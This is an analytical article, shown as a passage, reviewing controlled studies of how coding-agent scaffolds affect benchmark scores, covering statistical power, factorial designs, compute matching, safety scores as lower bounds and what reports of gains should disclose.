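None of these differences is significant, but the scaffold may still matter. GPT-4o scored 27 points higher with Tool Calling than with ReAct, with a 95% interval from roughly 10 points in ReAct's favour to more than 60 in Tool Calling's. That range is consistent with the scaffold having no effect or determining most of the score.

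The study was also unlikely to settle the question. An enhancement that truly adds 20 percentage points, by winning 30% of tasks and losing 10%, would delight most buyers. But in a comparison on 15 tasks with one attempt each, its gain would be significant under McNemar's test only about 10% of the time. On 100 tasks, the figure would be almost 90%.

When Sonnet 4.6 repeated the Tool Calling tasks with nothing changed, its score rose from 73.3% to 86.7% because two tasks went from fail to pass. Noise alone therefore produced a change half as large as the largest gap between scaffolds, which was four tasks.

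ReAct came last with every model, which is further but weak evidence that it is the weaker scaffold here, because all three models attempted the same 15 tasks and any peculiarity of that sample could affect them all. The paper presents the results as estimates and doesn't claim a significant effect, which seems right. A buyer could reasonably avoid ReAct on this evidence if the alternatives cost the same, but showing that the scaffolds are equally good would take hundreds of tasks.

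## What controlled comparisons of scaffolds have found

Some researchers think the choice of scaffold often affects an agent's score more than the choice of model does. Others think it mostly changes what the agent costs to run. Both sides can cite comparisons that kept the model and the tasks fixed, so confounding alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

### Two views of what a scaffold changes

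Zhang and colleagues defend the first view in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, but only for long tasks and models of similar ability. In those cases, they expect scores to vary at least as much between scaffolds as between models. They reason that a model sees only the text its scaffold passes on, so even a better model can't make up for feedback it never receives. The scaffold also determines what stays in view, how soon the model learns of an error and whether it gets a chance to recover.

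Much of the paper's evidence comes from public leaderboards, where scaffolds differ in many ways at once. But the paper also reports an experiment that ran three models in three scaffolds on the same 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice each. The "improved" scaffold compresses the conversation and retries failed tool calls. The "full" one also checks the work after every step and can return to an earlier state.

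| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Going from the minimal scaffold to the full one added 8.5 to 13 points, while the best and worst models within any one scaffold were 2.5 to 5 points apart. The variance between scaffolds was on average 7.8 times the variance between models.

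The gains are probably real, since each would have a standard error of about 3 points at the noise levels assumed in the earlier example (a 20-point spread in effects between tasks and a 13% flip rate). The ratio of 7.8 is much weaker evidence, because Zhang and colleagues chose models that were close together on a leaderboard and scaffolds they expected to differ. They also count six reversals in the ranking of two models, out of nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a half-point gap, which is one pass in 200 attempts. The full scaffold's extra checks probably also used more compute.

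Liu and Han's rerun study takes the opposing view. Its full title gives "Tokens, Mostly" as the answer to the question of what a harness buys.

### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

METR's February 2026 comparison fits the second view. A staff member measured the time horizons of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared them with METR's own results for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop, but Triframe is more elaborate than Codex. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals.

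Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million, regardless of scaffold. When METR bootstrapped its results, Claude Code outscored ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex outscored Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is significant. These percentages don't show how large a difference could be, since a figure near 50% can come from two equally good scaffolds or from very noisy data.

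Claude Code's results had not clearly levelled off within 8 million tokens, so it might have needed more tokens than ReAct. METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. The staff member also read transcripts from tasks on which the products had done much worse than METR's scaffolds. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. This search could only help the products, but they still did not outperform METR's scaffolds.

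METR notes that its adapters for the two products were rough and that prompting the models not to give up early might have helped moderately. GPT-5-Codex, a related model, might suit Codex better than GPT-5 does, though the staff member doubts that it would more than double the time horizon. METR also notes that the products are built for people who check on the work. Its tasks have no user, yet GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help.

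Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. Each product was therefore compared with the METR scaffold that seemed to suit its model better. Both models are now several releases behind the latest.

### Three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench Pro

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) argue that developers should choose a scaffold and model together, based on the pair's pass rate within limits on tokens and waiting time. They ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Each combination attempted each task once, for a total of 300 attempts, with a 15-minute limit on each.

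| Scaffold | Pass rate, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Pass rate, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |

Goose scored 8 points lower than OpenCode with MiniMax (95% interval from 18 points lower to no difference) and 2 points lower with Qwen (from 12 points lower to 8 points higher). OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK tied on both models. With only 50 tasks and one run, these results don't rule out a difference of several points between any of the scaffolds.

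The headline result, that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, is doubtful. Goose's figure for Qwen works out to about 13,500 tokens per attempt over 18 turns, or 750 per turn, but resending the conversation at every turn should take far more. Goose reports only a single total, while the other two scaffolds report prompt, output and cached tokens. Vats and Golev acknowledge this difference in accounting but consider the ratio robust. The comparison between OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK is more reliable because both report token counts in the same form. OpenCode used 1.4 to 1.8 times as many tokens as OpenHands-SDK.

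### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether work on scaffolds steadily raises scores by comparing 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a command-line coding agent. Every release used the same self-hosted model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, so that the model could not change between releases. Each release attempted the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, for a total of 3,500 attempts.

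Scores ranged from 23% to 39%, with a mean of 30.5%, and some of the highest came from early releases. The rank correlation between release order and score was 0.208 (p = 0.231). By a standard approximation, its 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.51, so a modest upward trend is still possible. Token use clearly rose, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. One release raised token use by 52% in a day with no change in the score.

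The two runs of each release agreed on 87.7% of task results. Ben Sghaier and colleagues take this as proof that the ups and downs between releases are real, which is too strong. At that rate of agreement, run noise alone gives a release's two-run average a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so the scores of 35 identical releases would typically span about 10 points. The observed span is 16, so some releases probably did differ, but many of the smaller ups and downs could be noise.

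Two features of the design may have hidden an improvement. The study stopped attempts after ten minutes, which could have hurt later releases because they took 18% more turns. It also left out one early release with a bug that disabled most tools, which was reasonable but made the early releases look better as a group.

### A newer test in which the plain scaffold did best

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested recent models on chains of 20 consecutive requests to change a real project's code. Each request starts a new conversation but keeps the code left by the previous request. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all the hidden tests. They compared mini-SWE-agent with three fuller scaffolds on 58 chains. The table gives each scaffold's difference from mini-SWE-agent in points, with 95% intervals.

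| Model | Codex CLI | OpenHands SDK | pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −13.8 (−26.7 to −1.7) | −8.6 (−21.3 to 3.4) | −6.9 (−17.5 to 3.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −6.9 (−15.5 to 0.0) | 0.0 (−9.3 to 10.0) | −15.5 (−27.3 to −4.7) |
| Kimi K3 | −5.2 (−17.9 to 7.8) | −3.4 (−15.3 to 8.1) | −13.8 (−26.8 to 0.0) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −29.3 (−42.1 to −16.9) | −17.2 (−28.6 to −7.0) | −13.8 (−24.6 to −4.5) |

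No scaffold raised the score of any model, and five of the twelve intervals lie entirely below zero. The differences are too large to support the view that the choice of scaffold is only a matter of cost, but they also don't support the view that extra engineering helps.

Small differences in accuracy per request become large differences in the share of chains completed. An agent that handles each request correctly 97% of the time and never repairs a mistake completes 54% of chains, while one at 96% completes 44%. The comparison also had only one attempt per chain, and the fuller scaffolds could not enforce the benchmark's total time limit on tools. Mini-SWE-agent may also have been better connected to the benchmark, because Cuadron and Gupta used it for their main experiments.

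### A large gain when the context window is tight

The clearest gain from a scaffold is in Lewis's test from August 2026. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. In the control condition, the model received the full conversation at every step, and the attempt ended when it no longer fitted. The enhanced configuration used the same scaffold software with context management switched on, which works as follows:

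1. New tool output enters the conversation in full.
2. Once the conversation fills about half the window, the scaffold shortens older outputs, keeping the beginning and end of each. The newest four stay whole, and the permitted length halves as an output's age doubles.
3. If the model repeats a failing command, or keeps rereading files without editing anything, the scaffold tells it to try something else.
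4. Fixed rules correct or block a few predictable command mistakes.

In one task, these rules cut a 26,684-character output to 512 characters. The scaffold does all of this without extra model calls. Lewis ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the same 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks at three window sizes, with a limit of 480 seconds per attempt.

| Context window, tokens | Solved with full conversation | Solved with context management | Difference, points (95% interval) |
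|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | 17.2 (10.7 to 23.7) |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | 6.5 (0.6 to 13.0) |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | −0.6 (−5.9 to 4.7) |

In the smallest window, the managed version solved 34 tasks that the control missed and missed 5 that the control solved. In the middle-sized window, the gain was borderline (exact paired test, p = 0.061). In the largest, almost no attempt filled the window, and the gain disappeared.

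The explanation is fairly convincing. An agent has to read code before it can edit it, and in a small window the control often ran out of room before it made an edit. Lewis estimated how much reading a task could require before half of the attempts would fill the window without an edit. Context management more than doubled that amount.

The same settings also helped three other models in the smallest context window. Complete solutions rose from 22 to 53 with Devstral, from 32 to 54 with Qwen3.8 and from 16 to 25 with Nemotron, though the Nemotron increase was not significant (p = 0.064). On 316 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, complete solutions rose from 31 to 72 in a tight context window but barely changed in a large one, from 101 to 99.

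Lewis did not match compute. In the smallest window, the managed version took 6,517 turns and read 80.7 million tokens, while the control took 3,280 and read 37.8 million. For the same tokens, the control could have made about two attempts at each task. The control was also a weak baseline because it stopped when the window filled. A control that dropped its oldest outputs would be a harder test and would show how much the shortening rule matters. Lewis also tested the measures only as a package, so the results don't show what the repetition warnings add.

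The small context window is unrealistic for most users of hosted models, but it resembles running a model on limited hardware. Even there, a larger window is better if it is available. The plain version solved 102 tasks with the large window, compared with 72 for the version with context management and the small window.

### When the effect depends on the model

A comparison on one model can't show whether a scaffold would help another model. The usual remedy is a crossed, or factorial, design, in which every model runs in every scaffold on the same tasks. This design can reveal that a scaffold's effect depends on the model, which an average would hide.

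| | Base scaffold | Enhanced scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Model B | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Average | 55% | 55% | 55% |

The scaffold's average effect is zero, yet it adds 10 points to model A and takes 10 from model B. An interaction residual measures how far each combination departs from what the averages predict:

residual = score − model's average − scaffold's average + overall average

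The residual for model A in the base scaffold is 50 − 55 − 55 + 55 = −5 points. If every residual were zero, the scaffold would have the same effect on every model.

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to how often agents finished normally with a gradable result. They crossed four scaffolds with several models on up to six benchmarks. OpenCode ranked first overall, but the rankings varied by model and benchmark, and the residuals for some pairings changed sign between benchmarks. Averaging over benchmarks would therefore hide some of the interaction too.

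*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) includes a comparison of a Claude model and a GPT model in two scaffolds, OpenHands and DSH, on 63 Terminal-Bench tasks. In OpenHands, Claude solved 36 tasks and GPT solved 31. In DSH, Claude solved 22 and GPT solved 33. Claude therefore solved 14 fewer tasks in DSH than in OpenHands, while GPT solved 2 more. This is one striking contrast from a study of 66 configurations, so the true difference is probably smaller.

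An interaction between model and scaffold is harder to establish than an average scaffold effect. With two models and two scaffolds, the difference between the two scaffold effects has about twice the standard error of their average, so detecting an interaction as large as a given average effect takes about four times as many tasks. A significant effect in one model and none in another isn't enough to show an interaction. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tests whether agents follow banking rules, the share of correct cases pooled over four models varied only from 87.3% to 92.1% across five scaffolds. One Qwen model scored 82.1% when it had to search for the policy and 93.6% when a reviewer checked its work, while one DeepSeek model showed no detectable scaffold effect. But the test of whether scaffold effects differed between models gave p = 0.07, with 156 cases per combination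 of model and scaffold.

Liu and Han's study gives firmer evidence. On its 45 hard tasks, the scaffolds' average scores across the seven models differed by at most 1.5 points, but the differences on single models varied in direction and reached 14 points. In both comparisons involving OpenCode on the larger task set, the difference between scaffolds varied significantly across the four models (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001). Liu and Han also cite Starace's preregistered GAIA comparison as finding a significant interaction between model and scaffold, although its scaffolds had unequal tools.

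### Why more tasks may not settle a ranking

Interactions also limit what a leaderboard can show about models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied 22 benchmarks from two collections. They asked how well a ranking would hold up with different tasks and scaffolds of the same kind. For n tasks and k scaffolds, their measure of a model ranking's reliability is

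R = M / [ M + T/n + A/k + E/(n × k) ]

M is the variance from lasting differences between models, T is the variance from models being better at particular tasks, A is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and E is the remaining variation. R runs from 0 to 1. With n tasks and k scaffolds, adding tasks shrinks T/n and E/(n × k) but not A/k. If A is as large as M and there are two scaffolds, R can't exceed 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67, however many tasks the benchmark has. With eight scaffolds, the limit is 0.89.

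On the nine benchmarks in the main collection, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete configurations, but only from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. A buyer can therefore rely on a ranking to choose a complete agent even when it is poor evidence of which model is best.

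Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely rankings of the same models would match under two scaffolds. The estimated agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947) and 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark (0.004 to 0.577). The second interval ranges from almost no agreement to moderate agreement.

These data are seriously limited because they are only partly crossed. Each of the nine benchmarks had two or three scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, 24 models were tested in 26 pairings with two scaffolds, so only two models ran in both. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, only one did. Estimates of the interaction between model and scaffold on these two benchmarks depend heavily on the statistical model's assumptions and on data from other benchmarks. Faults like the ungraded tau-bench attempts that Liu found would also look like scaffold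 effects.

Scaffolds might also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its average score. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that choosing the best scaffold for each CORE-Bench task, after seeing the results, gives a perfect score for both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. But choosing the best of three attempts with one scaffold would also raise the score. If each attempt had an 80% chance of success, at least one of the three would succeed on 99% of tasks. Liu and Han, who did use reruns as a control, found no sign that their scaffolds reliably solved different tasks.

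### Which explanations researchers have tested

Five differences between the studies could explain why some found large effects and others found none.

| Explanation | Tested by varying it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Context limits | Yes, by Lewis | The gain vanished on SWE-bench tasks when there was ample room |
| Model | Yes, in crossed designs | Effects differ between models, but the cause is mostly unknown |
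| Number of reruns | Yes, by Liu and Han | Some gaps of 3 to 11 points vanished or lost significance |
| Quality of the base | Partly, by Zhang and colleagues | The same scaffold gained less over a better base |
| Type of task | Only in exploratory comparisons | Suggestive |

Lack of reruns could explain many small gains, but not effects as large as Lewis's 17 points.

How much a scaffold helps probably depends a great deal on the quality of the base it is compared with. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the full scaffold scored 8.5 to 13 points higher than the minimal one but only 1.5 to 9 points higher than the improved one. Memory limits held back both Lewis's control and the household-task agent that Zeng and colleagues improved. Claude Code, Codex and METR's scaffolds all let the model work for millions of tokens, which leaves less for further scaffolding to fix.

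*Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models with each of seven scaffolds on 274 tasks and found mixed evidence for the common expectation that stronger models depend less on their scaffold. When a score of 0.8 on a task counted as success, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (a correlation of −0.73). When only full marks counted, the correlation was +0.16, but with ten models that figure is compatible with a sizeable relationship in either direction.

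The evidence on task type is the thinnest. On the eight Terminal-Bench Pro tasks that required writing new code, OpenHands-SDK passed 11 of 16 attempts (69%), and the other two scaffolds each passed 6 (38%). This was the most striking result among eight task categories. Arjmandi's opposite results for codebase and contest problems also came from a split chosen after the fact.

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports that models asked to write one missing method in a file did worse in the SWE-agent scaffold with ten steps than with no scaffold. A model trained for that scaffold needed 75 steps to catch up. But the prompt used without the scaffold included the file's contents, while the agent had to use some of its steps to find them. Providing the contents in both conditions would show whether the scaffold is unsuited to such tasks or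 the agent did worse because it started with less information.

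## Choosing a study design and checking a published claim

A comparison with reruns, matched compute, a placebo and several models can cost dozens of times as much as a single run, so most teams have to choose which false explanations to rule out. The table lists common designs from weakest to strongest. One unit of cost is one run of one configuration over the task set. An "arm" is one of the conditions in an experiment, and designs with reruns have three runs per arm.

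| Design | What it rules out | What it leaves open | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New enhanced run against an old baseline | Almost nothing | Changes in tasks, model, grader or machines; chance | 1 |
| Both configurations now, on separate task sets | Changes over time | Easier tasks on one side; chance | 2 |
| One run each on the same tasks | Different tasks | Chance; extra compute | 2 |
| Same tasks, with reruns | One lucky or unlucky run | Extra compute; the cause of the gain | 6 |
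| Reruns plus compute-matched and placebo arms | Extra compute or extra text as the whole explanation | Whether other models gain | 12 |
| Full factorial: those four arms on three models | Generalising from a single model | Untested models; how people use the tool | 36 |
| Random assignment of real users | Differences between the people who choose each configuration | The cause of the gain; withheld tasks; dropouts | Paid time: 50 people for 8 hours at $50 an hour is $20,000 |

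Giving both configurations the same tasks takes no more compute than giving them separate ones, so there is rarely a reason to use separate tasks. The later figures are too low if the enhancement uses much more compute than the base. If it uses five times as much, the compute-matched and placebo arms do too, and the four-arm design takes 48 units of compute instead of 12.

A trial with real users comes last because it measures what people gain in practice but usually can't show why. None of these designs protects against leaked answers, grader shortcuts, dropped attempts or picking the best of many configurations, so those need separate checks.

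### What preregistration adds

Researchers who have seen their results can choose the subgroup, counting rule or margin that makes a gain appear. If they preregister, readers can compare the published analysis with a dated plan, and a failed prediction is harder to omit unnoticed.

Before auditing published AI evaluations in *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) stated which results would count against their thesis that such papers report too little. One was that at least half of the papers testing models capable of extended reasoning would disclose whether it was on, but 21.2% did. They also predicted that papers with negative conclusions would test models further behind the best available, but they report that their test found no such effect.

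A study can go wrong even with a plan. Starace departed from the plan on tools and reasoning, and never made a planned submission to GAIA's held-out test set. Readers can learn from the published list of deviations that every score comes from questions whose answers are public.

For an internal test, a dated file that nobody edits afterwards serves the same purpose. It should list the two configurations, the tasks, the number of runs, the main comparison, the rule for failed attempts and the smallest gain that would change the decision.

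### How the decision sets the design

Buyers mostly fear false gains and safety evaluators mostly fear missed ones, so they need to look at opposite ends of a result's uncertainty interval. Suppose a scaffold adds 4 points, with a 95% interval from −1 to 9. A buyer who needs at least 2 points to cover the extra cost should hold off, because the lower end is below 2. An evaluator who would demand extra safeguards for a 6-point gain can't rule one out, because the upper end is above 6. If neither can afford more runs, the buyer keeps the base configuration and the evaluator assumes that a 6-point gain is possible.

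A buyer can usually rely on paired runs, with reruns, on the company's own recent tasks, ideally adding an arm that spends the same money on something simpler. A buyer can leave out the placebo, but a researcher needs it to claim that a particular mechanism works, and needs several models to claim that it works in general.

A safety evaluator can often skip the placebo and equal budgets. The money is better spent on trying more scaffolds, allowing longer runs, and checking failed attempts for crashes, refusals and formatting errors that could hide an ability. Statistical power matters more to the evaluator than to the buyer, because a small test that finds nothing may be falsely reassuring.

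### Safety scores as lower bounds

METR treats its time horizons as lower bounds on what models can do. According to Starace, METR writes in the limitations appendix of its time-horizon paper that proper elicitation can make a very large difference to performance. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and put less work into the others.

A model can score much higher with a good setup than with a quick one. Starace cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. The 33% score was a true lower bound on what the model could do, but not a very useful one.

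A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the successes are genuine. Leaked answers, a faulty grader, or reporting the luckiest of many scaffolds can push the score above the model's real ability. An evaluator who has tried ten scaffolds should therefore rerun the best one before quoting its score. METR's uneven tuning doesn't invalidate any single lower bound, but some bounds may be much closer to the true ability than others, which makes differences between models harder to interpret.

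### What published evaluations leave out

Academic papers often test older models in plain setups. Gringras and Salahshoor tried to measure how far behind these papers are. They used a language model to extract details from 18,574 papers on medicine, law, coding, education, science and other applied subjects, and obtained the full text of 4,766. They compared the best model each paper tested with the best model available at the time, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

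The median paper's model was 10.85 index points behind, about 1.4 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 5.5 points a year. These figures come from the roughly 12,700 papers whose model had a score on the index. The 4,766 full texts supply the evidence on disclosure:

- Of 524 papers that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, 111 disclosed whether reasoning was on.
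- Only 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation.

Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts in the whole collection drew conclusions about "AI" in general, although each paper had tested particular models.

The size of the gap depends on assumptions about test dates and model versions. Most papers don't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. They also counted "ChatGPT" with no version given as GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they inferred the version from the date instead, the median gap fell to 9.01 points, which is still large.

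The audit doesn't show that any paper's result is wrong, or that a newer model in a better scaffold would have succeeded. Gringras and Salahshoor say that only rerunning the studies could establish that. But the disclosure figures alone are a good reason not to read "AI can't do this" as a finding about current systems. If a paper omits the reasoning setting and tools, readers can't tell whether a poor result came from the model or the setup.

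### Why comparing models needs different rules

A safety evaluator wants to know the best a model can do in any scaffold an attacker might use. If p(M, h) is the pass rate of model M in scaffold h, the quantity of interest is

C(M) = the largest p(M, h) over all available scaffolds h

Apart from noise, every scaffold the evaluator tries gives a lower bound on C(M), and a better scaffold gives a tighter bound. It is therefore right to use the best known scaffold, even if it was built for that one model.

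The same approach doesn't work for ranking models. Suppose model A scores 62% in a scaffold that experts tuned for a month, and model B scores 55% in a standard one. Then C(A) is at least 62% and C(B) is at least 55%, but we can't tell which is larger, because model B might reach 70% with a month of tuning.

Zhang and colleagues accept two kinds of comparison between models, those that run every model in one specified scaffold and those that vary models and scaffolds together in a factorial design. In their example, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in one standard scaffold. A boost like the 9.5 points that Claude Opus 4.5 gained in Claude Code would have moved the lowest-scoring model to first place.

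A single scaffold isn't neutral either, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because it may suit some models better than others. Someone choosing between finished products can reasonably compare each model in its own best scaffold. The evaluator should then give every model similar tuning effort and a similar budget, and describe the result as a ranking of products.

### Zhipu AI's 2.4-point gain

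Zhipu AI, a Chinese model developer, advertises that its coding scaffold, ZCode, scores 2.4 points higher than Claude Code when both run the same Zhipu model. Liu and Han cite the claim from a company post of 11 August 2026, *ZCode: the official harness for GLM-5.3*.

Using the same model in both scaffolds removes one obvious confounder. But Liu and Han's brief account of the claim doesn't give the benchmark, the number of tasks and runs, or an interval. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, doesn't supply those details either, since it reports many of the model's results in Claude Code but has no ZCode score.

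The card shows that the name "Claude Code" does not fully describe the base. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, Zhipu turned off Tool Search, allowed up to 128,000 tokens of output, and stopped attempts after 600 turns or ten hours. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it allowed about half as many tokens and set a six-hour limit. A reader would need these settings for both scaffolds to judge the 2.4-point difference.

If the claim came from one run each of ZCode and Claude Code on 500 tasks, a lead of 2.4 points would be 12 tasks. At the flip rates Liu and Han found, their results would differ on about 66 tasks, with ZCode alone solving 39 and Claude Code alone solving 27. McNemar's test then gives a p-value of about 0.18, and the 95% interval for the lead runs from −0.8 to 5.6 points. Establishing a gain of this size on a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified would probably take about six or seven runs per side.

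A vendor's scaffold may suit the vendor's own model. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another. But when Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in DeepSeek's own scaffold, it solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks, the same number as in its first run in Claude Code. That test was too small to settle the matter, since a 2.4-point difference is about one task in 45.

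The public evidence shows only that Zhipu reports a small lead with its own model. Without reruns or an interval, the true gain could easily be zero, and there is no reason to expect it with another company's model. Compute, tuning on the benchmark's tasks or leaked answers could also explain the lead. A company considering ZCode should run both scaffolds on its own tasks and compare costs as well as pass rates. The cost difference may be easier to detect, as it was when Liu and Han tested another Zhipu model, GLM-5.3-Flash.

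### GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that an agent has to work out without instructions. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes these results from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test.

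The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. These two memory features are the enhancement, and the raw difference between the setups is 29.7 points.

Those two scores alone don't show the reasoning effort, the cost or the number of runs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the reasoning effort and cost for the preceding model, which ARC Prize tested in the same two kinds of setup.

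| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapted score | Difference, points | Standard cost | Adapted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

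GPT-6 Astra's gain on these games is clearly real. It appears at all six effort levels, and the smallest difference is far larger than ordinary variation between runs. Extra spending can't explain the gain, because the adapted setup was cheaper every time.

The exact size is less certain. ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run, without averaging scores, and to cap the cost of a run at $10,000. Every cost in the table is higher, so the policy may not describe these runs exactly. In the standard setup, the model did worse at low effort than with no reasoning. Repeated runs would show whether that was chance.

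ARC Prize changed the two memory features together, so it is also unclear which matters more. One plausible explanation for the difference between the setups is that the standard one makes the model repeat reasoning it has already done. This is consistent with ARC Prize's finding that the adapted setup used 49% fewer tokens in the 167 cases where both setups solved a game at the same effort level, although that figure excludes games that only one setup solved. Like Lewis's tests with a small context window, the comparison may partly measure how much the base configuration holds the model back.

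GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% score shows what the model can do on these games with OpenAI's memory features, so it is the right figure for judging whether the complete system can solve them. The 70.3% score is the right one for comparisons with other companies' models on the standard setup. Neither score shows how much the memory features would help on other work, and ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and a narrow scope.

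An earlier comparison mixed the two kinds of score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, ahead of Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. OpenAI had not used the official test environment. The result shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could exceed its standard score, but doesn't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol was the better model, since Opus 5 might also have improved with a setup designed for it. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, saw "a potential parity issue" in such settings but considered them acceptable if developers clearly report the settings and cost.

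### What every report of a gain should disclose

Authors tend to report the model's name and omit the rest of the configuration. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Ko and colleagues' review of 159 papers in leading medical journals. Of these, 96.9% gave the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 6.3% reported on web access. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for evaluations, whose minimum requirements include the exact model and whether reasoning was on.

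Complete logs are better still. The framework built by Menzo and colleagues saves each run's settings, actions, files, token use and the evidence behind its score, so others can regrade the work without running the model again. When a team can't publish its logs, a claimed gain should come with at least these facts:

- the exact model version, the provider and the dates of the runs, for both configurations
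- both scaffolds' versions and settings, including prompts, tools, reasoning effort and limits
- the tasks, how the team chose them, and whether it used any of them for tuning
- the number of runs per configuration, the spread between identical runs, and the difference with its interval
- the number of attempts that the team dropped, repeated or cut short on each side
- tokens and cost per task on each side
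- how many configurations the team tried before choosing the one it reports
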